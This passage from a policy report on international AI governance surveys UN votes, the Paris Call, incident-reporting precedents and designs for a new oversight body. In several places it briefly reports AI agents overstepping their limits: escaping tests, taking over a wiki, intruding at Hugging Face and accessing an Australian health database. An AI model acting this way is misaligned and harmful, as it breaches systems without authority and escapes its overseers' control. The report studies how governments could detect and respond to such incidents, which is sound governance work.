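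Russia's deputy representative, Dmitry Chumakov, said Western states were using tricks to delay important decisions. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.

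Most of the opponents were probably not rejecting the Panel itself, since America's allies in Europe and Asia had voted for it in February. But their opposition shows that support for a UN body can shrink quickly when a resolution about it also takes sides on technology sharing. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

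Even a unanimous vote would not have given the UN access to any AI model.

### The institutes' network and the US–China channel

National AI safety institutes have the technical staff that most UN bodies lack. Their network began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

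The institutes run joint exercises in which several of them test the same model and compare their methods. Small differences in method can change a result considerably. For example, if one institute gives an agent live internet access and another does not, their figures for unauthorized actions are weak evidence of which model is safer. A common method would let a government without its own laboratory make some use of results from abroad.

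Each institute brings only the access it already has. The EU can demand information by law, while the British institute largely relies on developers' cooperation. Kenya's membership gives its officials contacts and testing methods, but no right to see what the British institute found in a particular model. China was not among the founding members.

After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the US government announced a separate arrangement with China that includes regular talks on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The channel's most valuable use may be to help the two governments establish that an attack came from an escaped AI agent and not from the other side's military.

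A communication channel does not oblige either side to report anything until they agree what must be reported. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but only promised in 1971 to notify each other immediately of an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. A similar agreement for AI would have to define which incidents require notification, which is harder for software than for a nuclear explosion.

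Such a bilateral promise may be easier to get than one made through the UN. CNews reported that at the Security Council in September, the American representative firmly opposed both global governance of AI and shifting responsibility to international organizations, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, some of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the leaders of nine states signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral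 AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

Press counts differ. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six states and ten companies, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and adding Sakana AI.

| Subject | What the signatories accepted | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A common framework for evaluating frontier models, with non-sensitive findings in a shared public repository | Which result would make a model too dangerous to release |
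| Outside evaluators | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Who decides when it is appropriate |
| Shutdown | Developers build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use | Who can order a shutdown, and what happens to copies elsewhere |
| Warnings | Sharing timely information about serious incidents and early signs of serious harm has value | Who must tell whom, and how soon |
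| Whistleblowers | Governments offer secure and confidential channels | Whether a warning would reach other countries |

The signatories committed to less on warnings than some reports suggest. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported that they would study creating a cooperation mechanism. In the text, they only recognize the value of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

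The Call is more ambitious than existing law in two ways. Its shutdown commitment expressly covers internal models, whereas lawyers still disagree about how far the EU's AI Act covers them. The Call also treats warning signs as worth reporting before anyone is harmed, so it would probably cover an incident like the agents' takeover of the German wiki.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The American companies that did sign partly make up for their government's absence, because they can keep their promises without its permission, but nobody can make them do so under the Call. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué set no timetable or sanctions.

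CeSIA, a French research centre that works on preventing major AI risks, said that the Call lacked enforcement power, according to Stanciuc. It had also complained of "zero constraint" after the New Delhi AI summit, in the title of its *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*. The criticism is fair about enforcement, but public promises can still have some legal effect, since a company that advertises a shutdown mechanism it never built may be deceiving its customers. They also give governments agreed wording to copy into law.

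The United Kingdom wants to give AI a prominent place in its 2027 G20 presidency. Because the United States and China both belong to the G20, that would be a better test of whether the commitments can spread to the countries that matter most.

### Four agencies and one precedent

Diseases that pass between animals and people raise a similar problem, because no single organization covers people, livestock and wildlife. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) formalized their cooperation in 2010. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) joined them in 2022, and the four then adopted a joint plan for 2022–2026.

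Coordination among existing bodies has achieved most where one agency held information that another needed. For instance, an animal influenza network run by the FAO and WOAH supplies data on viruses in birds and pigs to the WHO's twice-yearly meetings on influenza vaccines. The WHO uses the data to decide which candidate vaccines to prepare in case an animal virus starts to spread among people. This required no new treaty, and the WHO could hardly have collected samples from so many farms by itself.

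The results are weaker where success depends on governments spending money. The agencies run a yearly survey on drug-resistant infections, in which countries assess themselves. By late 2023, 178 countries had written national plans, but only 11% of countries reported having a national budget for theirs. Joint guidance evidently helped governments write plans but did much less to get them carried out.

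Coordination costs little compared with the work it is meant to produce. When the agencies opened a joint trust fund on drug resistance in 2019, the first contribution was $5 million from the Netherlands. In 2024 the General Assembly set a target of $100 million to help at least 60% of countries fund their plans by 2030. Contributions are voluntary, so the programme depends on donors staying interested.

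During the search for the origin of COVID-19, cooperation stalled over access to data. The international team that the WHO sent to Wuhan in early 2021 included a WOAH expert, and the FAO also took part. The WHO's Director-General later said that the team had difficulty getting raw data. In 2025 the WHO's scientific advisers reported that China had still not supplied important information, including genetic sequences from early patients. Human and animal health experts were working together, as the arrangement intended, but none of their organizations could compel China to hand over the data.

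The comparison with AI is imperfect. The health agencies already had laboratories, national contacts and decades of experience in their own fields, whereas most UN bodies are new to frontier models. But a few companies hold most of the relevant AI records, so an AI mechanism would need far fewer sources than a system that monitors farms worldwide.

### How to set up a mechanism that works

A useful mechanism for AI incidents needs four things, and the participants can agree on all of them without amending a treaty.

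1. **A lead body.** If ten institutes all exchange reports directly, they need 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 separate links. With one body in the middle they need nine. The British institute could analyse reports well, but China might not send it any. The ITU has both China and the United States as members but much less expertise in AI agents. A sensible compromise would be for an institute to lead the analysis and for the ITU to pass warnings to governments that have no institute.
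2. **A shared incident form.** It should ask which model was involved, what it did, whether it is still running and which countries' systems it reached. It should also list technical traces, such as account names and network addresses, so that others can search their own records. The damage can come later, because a victim often doesn't know it at first.
3. **A deadline for notice.** Under the International Health Regulations, states have 24 hours to notify the WHO after assessing that an event may be an international emergency. An AI deadline could work the same way, but it should start when the developer or victim has good reason to suspect an incident. Waiting for certainty could take weeks.
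4. **A budget.** One person on duty at all times means 168 hours a week, which takes at least five full-time staff once leave and illness are included. The participants would also need to pay for translation, secure systems and analysts.

The Hugging Face incident illustrates what the form could add. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had promptly sent their technical traces to the same place, an analyst might have connected the takeover of OpenAI's software store with the later intrusion several days before the companies did. The attack would still have happened, and the analyst could have made the connection only if some of the traces matched.

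Most incidents begin at a company, so a reporting deadline that binds only governments would not be enough. Coordination can settle the wording and timing, but each participating government would have to impose the same reporting duty on developers through its own laws. Each government would also need legal permission to share the reports abroad, with protection for trade secrets and for details that could help attackers.

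The money should probably not come from the UN's regular budget alone. Members owed that budget a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026), and the Secretary-General warned that the organization could run out of cash by July 2026. The 2026 budget cuts funds by about 15% and staff by nearly 19%, as the United Nations announced when the General Assembly adopted it. Fixed contributions from participating governments, ideally promised for several years, would be safer.

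### How failure shows

A coordination mechanism can fail without anyone noticing, because its members keep meeting and publishing. An empty incident register could mean either that there were no incidents or that nobody reported them.

A simple check is to compare the register with the news. If officials keep learning of incidents from journalists, as the European Commission did in 2026, either developers are not reporting them or authorities are not sharing the reports. The lead body should also publish how long each report took to arrive, counted from both the incident and its discovery. An 84-day delay like the one in the Medicare case would then be visible even if the developer had met its deadline.

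The lead body could also use a drill as a check, because a directory of contacts is of little use if half of them take more than a day to reply. It could send a fictional alert on a Sunday night and measure how long each participant takes to find someone who can search the relevant logs.

Researchers can also estimate how many incidents are missing from the register. Suppose the register contains 30 incidents in a year, independent researchers find 20 by other means, and 8 appear on both lists. The register then includes 40% of the incidents the researchers found. If it includes the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 30 / 0.4 = 75. Epidemiologists use this method to estimate unreported cases of disease. It assumes the two lists are independent, but a dramatic incident is likely to appear on both, so the real number would probably be higher than 75.

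## How an existing mandate can be extended

A voluntary incident register omits any incident that a government or developer chooses not to report. States can partly address this by widening an existing body's mandate, as they have done several times, usually after a disaster.

### Five legal routes

The table lists the routes from easiest to hardest. The order reflects current politics as well as procedure, since a Security Council resolution can take effect within hours if the great powers agree.

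| Route | Vote or ratification | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| A new reading of the treaty, confirmed by practice | No fixed vote, though an assembly can endorse the reading by resolution | All members, if they go along with it |
| Regulations under an existing rule-making power | At the WHO, a simple majority of the Health Assembly and no ratification | Every member that does not opt out in time |
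| An amendment to the founding treaty | At the WHO, two-thirds of the Health Assembly, then acceptance by two-thirds of members. At the ITU, two-thirds of the delegations, then ratification | All members at the WHO, only those that ratify at the ITU |
| A protocol, meaning a new treaty attached to the old one | Whatever number of ratifications the protocol sets | Only the states that join |
| A binding Security Council resolution | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | All UN members |

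A new interpretation can greatly change how a treaty works. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members for the Security Council's main decisions, which seems to require all five to vote yes. But UN members have accepted since the 1940s that an abstention does not block a decision, and the International Court of Justice confirmed this in 1971. The WHO's failure in 1996 shows that although practice can broaden the meaning of a treaty's words, it can't give an agency a function that its members never gave it.

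Regulations are quicker than treaty amendments because no parliament has to ratify them, but any member can opt out, including those that matter most. In July 2025 the United States rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations that the Health Assembly had agreed the year before. If the WHO could regulate AI models in the same way, the United States, where most leading developers are based, could opt out of those rules too.

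An adopted amendment may never take effect. In 1965 the World Health Assembly voted for an amendment allowing it to suspend or exclude members that practised racial discrimination. Six decades later, too few members had accepted the amendment for it to take effect.

### Three precedents

| | IMO: ship and port security | WHO: International Health Regulations | Security Council: Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|---|
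| Shock | The attacks of 11 September 2001 | The SARS epidemic of 2003 | The exposure of a nuclear smuggling network in 2003–2004 |
| Who led | The United States | The WHO's own staff, more than any single state | The United States |
| Existing staff | A safety committee that had worked on ship hijackings since the 1980s | An outbreak response network dating from 2000 | Very few, though a counter-terrorism committee served as a model |
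| Adopted | December 2002 | May 2005 | April 2004 |
| Binding from | July 2004 | June 2007 | The day of the vote |

The IMO's founding treaty refers to maritime safety, which for most of the organization's history meant protection from storms, fires and collisions. After the 2001 attacks, its members read "safety" to include protection from terrorists. They then added a security chapter and a detailed code to SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. Ships on international voyages needed a security plan, an officer responsible for it and a silent alarm. The ports that served them also needed plans, which extended the IMO's rules to facilities on land.

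States did not have to ratify any of these changes. Under SOLAS, an amendment of this kind takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. Shipowners also had a strong reason to comply, because a port could turn away a ship without a valid security certificate, and few owners could do without access to American ports.

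Treating silence as consent to amendments would suit AI because rules become outdated quickly, but someone would have to decide whose objections count. Weighting objections by computing power instead of shipping tonnage would probably let the United States block any amendment by itself. Without that weighting, a large majority could adopt rules that the United States, as the main host of computing power, would ignore.

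The WHO's older regulations had covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever since the early 1980s. The Health Assembly asked for a revision in 1995, but the work went slowly until SARS, a new respiratory disease that killed 774 people, spread from southern China. The first cases date from November 2002, and China reported the outbreak to the WHO in February 2003. The regulations did not oblige China to report SARS because it was not one of the three diseases they covered.

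The new regulations replaced the list with a general duty. A government must assess a worrying event and notify the WHO within 24 hours of completing the assessment if the event meets at least two of four criteria: its effect on public health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread across borders, and it could lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. Lawyers call this an all-hazards rule because it applies whatever the cause, so it also covers chemical and radioactive releases.

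During the 2003 SARS outbreak, the WHO's staff issued global alerts and advised travellers to avoid affected cities, although the International Health Regulations gave them no clear authority to do so. Most governments accepted the advice, and the revised regulations then wrote much of that practice into law.

Resolution 1540 differed from both of these because the Council legislated for every country, including those without a vote. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had been selling nuclear technology abroad, and the treaties on weapons of mass destruction mostly addressed governments, not private smugglers. President Bush proposed a resolution in September 2003. The permanent members negotiated the text largely among themselves, and the Council adopted it unanimously on 28 April 2004. The resolution requires every state to prohibit private persons and groups from making or acquiring nuclear,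 chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials.

Several governments, including India, complained that the Council was acting as a world legislature. States had six months to report on their laws, but after two years only about 130 had done so. The committee that reads the reports has a small group of experts and no power to punish anyone. The Council has nevertheless renewed the committee's mandate repeatedly, most recently until 2032.

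In each case the wider mandate stayed close to what the body already did. Ship inspectors could learn to check a security plan, and disease specialists could investigate an unfamiliar virus. No agency's existing work is that close to AI. The United States, which led two of the three changes, now opposes global rules on AI. The shock has also been much smaller. The incidents of summer 2026 alarmed governments but are not known to have killed anyone.

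### The 24-hour rule and the Medicare case

Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health database 84 days after it happened. An all-hazards rule for AI could have shortened that delay, depending on when OpenAI knew about the access.

If the WHO's four questions applied to AI incidents, and "spread across borders" meant that a system had reached computers in another country, the United States would have had to give notice of the Medicare case. The case involved no known serious damage, but it was unexpected and crossed a border, and two yes answers are enough to require notice. A list of dangerous capabilities might not have covered the case, because looking up health statistics would not be on it.

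The International Health Regulations give governments 48 hours to assess urgent reports and another 24 hours to give notice. On the same schedule, if an AI developer told its own government about a catastrophic capability on the day it found out, notice would be due within about three days.

| When the developer finds out | Deadline for notice | Compared with 10 September |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June, two days after the access | 23 June | 79 days earlier |
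| 8 September | 11 September | One day later |

The rule is therefore worth between eleven weeks and nothing, depending on how closely the developer monitors its agents.

The WHO's power to act on unofficial reports, including news stories, may be just as useful. It can ask the government concerned to verify a report, and that government has 24 hours to give a first reply. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, four days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents. An AI body with the same power could have responded that day by asking every government that hosts a major developer to have the companies search their logs. The attack had already ended, but OpenAI might have begun shutting down the agents sooner.

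Speakers at the Security Council in September 2026 asked for something similar. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, and Sam Altman called for rapid reporting and secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts. No treaty supports either proposal yet. The WHO can't supply one because it can make regulations only on a closed list of health subjects.

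### The ITU after Doha

The ITU's members had an opportunity to widen its mandate at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha in November 2026. The conference meets every four years and can amend the ITU's Constitution. The 2026 meeting also set the organization's strategy through 2031, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Plenipotentiary Conference opens in Doha to tackle key global technology challenges* (2026).

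The members chose a modest role in AI. According to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026), the 179 states that took part agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international standards and help developing countries build skills. None of these involves overseeing developers. An amendment would have needed roughly 120 votes, two-thirds of those present, and would then have bound only the states that ratified it. The next regular chance is in 2030, though members can hold an extraordinary conference sooner if two-thirds of all 194 ask for it.

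The ITU can extend its standards work without changing its treaty. It could, for example, standardize how an AI agent identifies itself to other computers and what a server records about an agent's visit. An escaped agent might give a false identity, but common records would make its movements easier to trace. These standards would help with autonomous replication, where cloud and network companies hold much of the evidence, but would do little about persuasion or automated research.

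The other possible vehicle is the AI for Good Global Commission, which political and technology leaders announced with the ITU in 2026. Its co-chairs are Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and the chief executive of Salesforce, Marc Benioff. The ITU's Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is its permanent vice-chair, and other UN agencies are also expected to take part, according to GDN Online. The commission can bring a problem to the attention of presidents and executives, but it can't compel developers to do anything, because the ITU itself has no such power. Another limitation is that Benioff's company sells AI agents. The commission's most useful product would probably be a draft that governments could adopt elsewhere, such as a common incident form.

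Any attempt to extend the ITU's mandate further would revive an old dispute. In 2012 a conference in Dubai revised the ITU's binding regulations on international telecommunications, but only 89 of the 144 states with a vote signed the new text at the end of the conference. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, largely because they feared it would give the ITU a say over the internet. Extending the mandate to AI would be a larger step, because AI models are further from telephone networks than the internet is.

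### The Security Council's briefing of 23 September 2026

The Security Council's legal mandate can cover AI more easily than any specialized agency's, because the UN Charter gives the Council the main responsibility for international peace and lets it decide what threatens that peace. However, the Council may not want to use this authority on AI.

The UN Security Council was slow to take up AI. The United Kingdom convened its first formal meeting on the subject in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). France called a briefing for 23 September 2026, during its presidency, which was the first to deal specifically with the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio told ambassadors that AI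 agents had done things "that would be crimes if committed by a human" and called for the licensing of frontier AI. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face also spoke.

France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain dual-use knowledge, which can serve peaceful or harmful ends, in computing, biology and chemistry. The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, notes that this argument would bring AI within the Council's remit. The argument is sound where weapons are concerned, because the 1996 opinion that limited the WHO's mandate left armaments to the UN itself.

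The argument covers less of the other risks. If an agent escapes from a test, nobody has used it as a weapon, so the Council would have to find under Article 39 of the Charter that the escape itself threatened the peace. That finding would allow it to impose sanctions and other binding measures. The Council has interpreted such threats broadly before. In 2014 it unanimously declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although no army had caused it. An AI system spreading through several countries' power grids would be at least as strong a case. A company's automated research programme would be a much harder one, because the danger would lie in what the company might build later.

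IPS Journal reported that members are reluctant to intrude on other UN agencies. This concern is more political than legal. The Security Council doesn't need an agency's permission to act against a threat to peace, but it has only 15 members, and the other 178 UN member states may prefer a forum where they have a vote.

The permanent members took quite different positions:

- The United States rejected global governance outright. Its delegate, Michael Kratsios, used President Trump's preferred word for AI when he said that "a globalist scheme of control for superintelligence" was unacceptable, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He told other governments to legislate for their own people.
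- China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. But Fu also accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and urged countries to promote open-source models, as AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports.
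- Russia said that each state should decide on its own controls, and that international dialogue should be between governments and rest on consensus, according to Xinhua.
- France wanted common rules within the UN. The United Kingdom called for "a single set of global principles and standards", in the words of the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

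China's support for oversight may therefore be real but selective. Open-source models are the hardest to control after release, so a rule that protected them would leave much of the replication problem unaddressed. The Egyptian site El Balad reports that in November Fu also warned against stretching national security too far. That warning suggests China would resist anything resembling American export controls.

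The Council also lacks people who could judge a technical claim. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) finds that the Council has no structured access to expertise on AI risks and has not worked out what Article 39 means for AI. It says the permanent members don't agree enough to create a dedicated body, and recommends regular briefings and better use of existing expert groups. On 18 November the Council's new informal group of experts, which covers technology as it relates to peace and security, held its first meeting, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Such a group can educate diplomats but has no right to see a developer's logs.

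### What a resolution modelled on 1540 could do

Resolution 1540 ordered each state to pass and enforce its own laws, and did not create an inspectorate. A resolution on AI could likewise require every state to make its developers secure their tests, keep logs, maintain a way to shut systems down and report serious incidents. It could also require a government that receives such a report to warn affected countries within 24 hours.

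This design fits the American and Russian positions better than a global regulator would, since national authorities would do all the regulating. But it would still be a binding international rule, and Kratsios objected even to discussions that might drift towards global governance. At present, France and the United Kingdom could probably hope for no more than an abstention from the United States, and even that seems unlikely.

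A narrower resolution has better prospects. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the Council to start with agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Council might not need a new text for this, because Resolution 1540 already requires states to control technology that could help someone make such weapons, if a treaty or the state's own control list covers it. A government that added certain biological AI models to its list would then have to control them under the resolution. At a briefing on the resolution in March 2026, China's Fu named AI among the technologies that people could misuse for weapons proliferation, according to People's Daily Online's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026).

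The five-question test shows what each extension would add. The middle column gives the results if ITU members agree to revise their binding regulations, and the last column gives the results if the Council adopts the broader resolution.

| Question | ITU with revised regulations | Security Council with a resolution on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | In part: agents and copies that move over networks | Yes for weapons and escaped systems, doubtful for persuasion and automated research |
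| Power | Duties on network operators, through their governments | Duties on every state to regulate its developers |
| Access | Network records that governments agree to share | National reports, but no inspection unless the resolution adds it |
| Trigger | Suspicious traffic, if the regulations define it | A serious incident, with notice within a set time |
| Reach | Only the states that accept the revision | All UN members, including the United States and China |

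Access remains the weakest answer in both columns. A state that wanted to protect its companies could report that it had excellent laws, and the committee would have no way to check.

### Should existing agencies take this on?

Nabil would rather build on existing institutions. He argues that one AI agency with a vague mandate would struggle with members whose values and strategic interests conflict, so the UN should begin with fields where it has an advantage. The UN could set up working groups to find those fields, develop voluntary frameworks, as the OECD has done, and help poorer countries assess risks they lack the staff to study. He also advises starting with civilian uses of AI, because the Security Council's permanent members are so divided on military ones.

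States evidently find it easier to give an agency a little more of the work it already does than to negotiate a new treaty. In November 2026, about 100 countries tried and failed to open negotiations on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, Global Issues reports. That same month, the ITU's members reached consensus on standards and training.

Nabil's case is weaker on catastrophic risks. He wrote before agents had broken into outside companies, when the long-term dangers seemed too uncertain to justify an institution. Some of those dangers are still uncertain, but a government can now describe an escaped agent precisely enough to write a reporting rule. Under a field-by-field approach, no agency is responsible for the model itself, however well each one regulates its own field.

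Adding the model to an existing agency's work carries its own risks. The most obvious is that the agency may lack expertise, and Nabil himself says the UN must invest in it. An agency that hires five AI specialists might have trouble keeping them, since frontier developers can pay far more. If they left, the agency would still have a legal duty to evaluate warnings that nobody on its staff understood. That could be worse than having no duty, because governments would assume that someone was evaluating the warnings properly.

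Extending the mandate could overload the ITU as well. The priorities agreed in Doha also include submarine cables, radio frequencies for lunar exploration, disaster warnings, children's safety online and connecting two billion people who are still offline. A delegate from a country with poor internet access could reasonably object to spending the ITU's budget on monitoring a few American and Chinese companies. Whenever money was short, the agency would have to choose between this monitoring and its oldest members' needs.

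Disputes over which body has authority would probably do the most damage in an emergency. If the ITU asked a developer's home state for information about a runaway agent, that state could answer that the matter concerned national security and belonged to the Security Council, which might then wait for technical advice from the ITU. Member states can prevent this with a clear instruction, as they did for disease with the 24-hour rule, but they have to agree on it before the emergency.

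Extending a mandate works well when an agency needs only one or two more powers over a subject it already knows, such as access to network records in the ITU's case. The IMO and the WHO could take on new tasks quickly because their staff, and the ministries they dealt with, already understood most of the work. Extension is poorly suited to examining frontier models, because an agency would have to recruit almost everyone it needed, negotiate access to the models from scratch and persuade its members to pay for both, which is most of the work of founding a new organization.

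## What a new international body would have to do

A new body is worth founding only if it would do something that existing organizations could not do with a modest change to their mandates. Starting with the tasks makes proposals easier to judge, though most proposals start with a model such as the IAEA.

### Which tasks nobody performs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that international institutions could perform and groups them into four possible institutions. Several of the researchers worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that such a body might monitor.

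| Function | Institution in their scheme | Who performs it internationally in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support safety research | AI Safety Project | The safety institutes' network, mainly on testing methods |
| Build agreement on opportunities and risks | Commission on Frontier AI | The UN's scientific panel |
| Develop frontier AI | Frontier AI Collaborative | Nobody |
| Give countries access to AI | Frontier AI Collaborative | Scattered aid and training programmes |
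| Set safety standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Technical standards bodies, and the EU for its own market |
| Help states apply the standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization | UN agencies, on a small scale |
| Monitor compliance | Advanced AI Governance Organization | The EU for its own market, nobody worldwide |
| Control inputs such as chips | Advanced AI Governance Organization | National export controls |

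No body monitors any of the five risks worldwide. Monitoring matters most for AI-accelerated research, where companies hold nearly all the evidence. Controlling inputs would help most with autonomous replication, since copies of a model need chips to run on. For loss of control, a new body would have to set common standards for sealing test environments. For cross-sector capabilities, it would have to secure agreement on the threshold at which developers warn software vendors and hospitals. For persuasion, it could do little more than test models and publish the results, because stronger measures would face objections on free-expression grounds.

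None of the eight functions covers receiving an urgent warning, passing it on and organizing a response. In 2024, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence did include emergency response among the "harder functions" that AI might one day require. After the incidents of 2026, emergency response should be among a new body's highest priorities.

A new body could leave scientific assessment and training to the organizations that already do some of both. It would be poorly suited to developing and distributing frontier models if it also had to police them. Ho and colleagues warn that a body that shares powerful general-purpose systems might spread dangerous capabilities, but they also suggest that access to safe models could persuade states to accept oversight. A separate fund could provide that access so that the inspectorate would not also be a supplier.

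### The Finnish-Norwegian call

Finland and Norway led the most direct request for such a body. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), dated 21 September, lists as signatories 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries, probably because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. By 20 November the total had reached 32 states and the Commission, according to *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026).

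The signatories made three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
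- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that can set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The third demand includes a trigger, which nearly all existing bodies lack, but the trigger leads only to a meeting. The signatories did not define the thresholds, choose who would measure them or decide what states could do after meeting. Enabling verification could mean sending inspectors into data centres or merely publishing a test method. There is also no timetable or budget, and the leaders asked UN members only to "explore" the idea.

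To meet the first demand, each government would have to make testing before deployment mandatory by law, because a company cannot make a test mandatory for itself. Such a test would still miss a model that the developer never plans to deploy, such as the research model in the Hugging Face attack.

Stanciuc reports that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed at the launch. Without the United States and China, a body could not reach most frontier developers directly. But the signatories include some large markets, and several designs for a new body depend on access to markets.

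### A framework from Barbados and an organization in Shanghai

On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He wants the framework to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries to apply these measures (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He also called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

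Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told reporters that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries would use it to build their own safety infrastructure. This makes the deadline more realistic but weakens the oversight. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* describes the summit's final declaration as a political appeal without firm funding and reports finding no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres hopes for initial pledges of about $3 billion for a fund to build AI skills and capacity, but the declaration names no donors. Countries need this capacity because a warning is of little use to a government that has nobody to act on it. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries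 have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, suggested a remedy that a small state could adopt by itself, which is to buy an AI service only if the contract lets the state cut it off in an emergency. This could work for a chatbot that a ministry uses, but not for an escaped agent that nobody in Barbados bought. President Macron proposed a larger version, requiring developers to accept the principles of the Paris Call before entering a market.

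Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, a year after China proposed the idea (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026). The founding members include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. According to EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the organization aims to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair.

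These aims are broad enough to include all five risks. However, the accounts of the signing mention no inspectors, thresholds or duty to report incidents, so the organization probably fails the five-question test on power, access and trigger. Its main advantage is China's membership. If the members later agreed on standards for frontier models, China could apply them to its own developers, though American companies would remain outside. Kazakhstan signed both the Shanghai agreement and the Finnish-Norwegian call, so at least one government sees no need to choose between them.

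### Four designs and the price of refusing

The designs differ mainly in what outsiders check and in what happens to a state that says no.

| Design | What outsiders verify | Who can refuse | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection, as at the IAEA | Declared data centres, chips and large training runs | Any state that stays out of the treaty or leaves it | Suspicion, loss of trade in chips, and sanctions if the Security Council agrees |
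| Common standards with national enforcement, as at ICAO | How well each national regulator applies the standards | Any member, by declaring that it departs from a standard | Other states may keep its products out |
| Certification of jurisdictions | Whether a state's laws and enforcement meet the standard | Any state, by not seeking a certificate | Loss of access to certified markets, and perhaps to chips |
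| A small club, as with the Financial Action Task Force | How well members and outsiders apply the club's rules | Any member can resist a new rule, while outsiders have no vote | A public listing that makes banks and investors wary |

A new body would have to carry out inspections, as the IAEA does. Nuclear operators keep accounts of their uranium and plutonium, and IAEA inspectors check states' declarations by taking samples, examining seals and reviewing camera recordings. The closest equivalent to nuclear material in AI is computing power. Suppose a training run needs 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The run would take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A data centre with 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days, but one with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on a limited number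 of very large sites.

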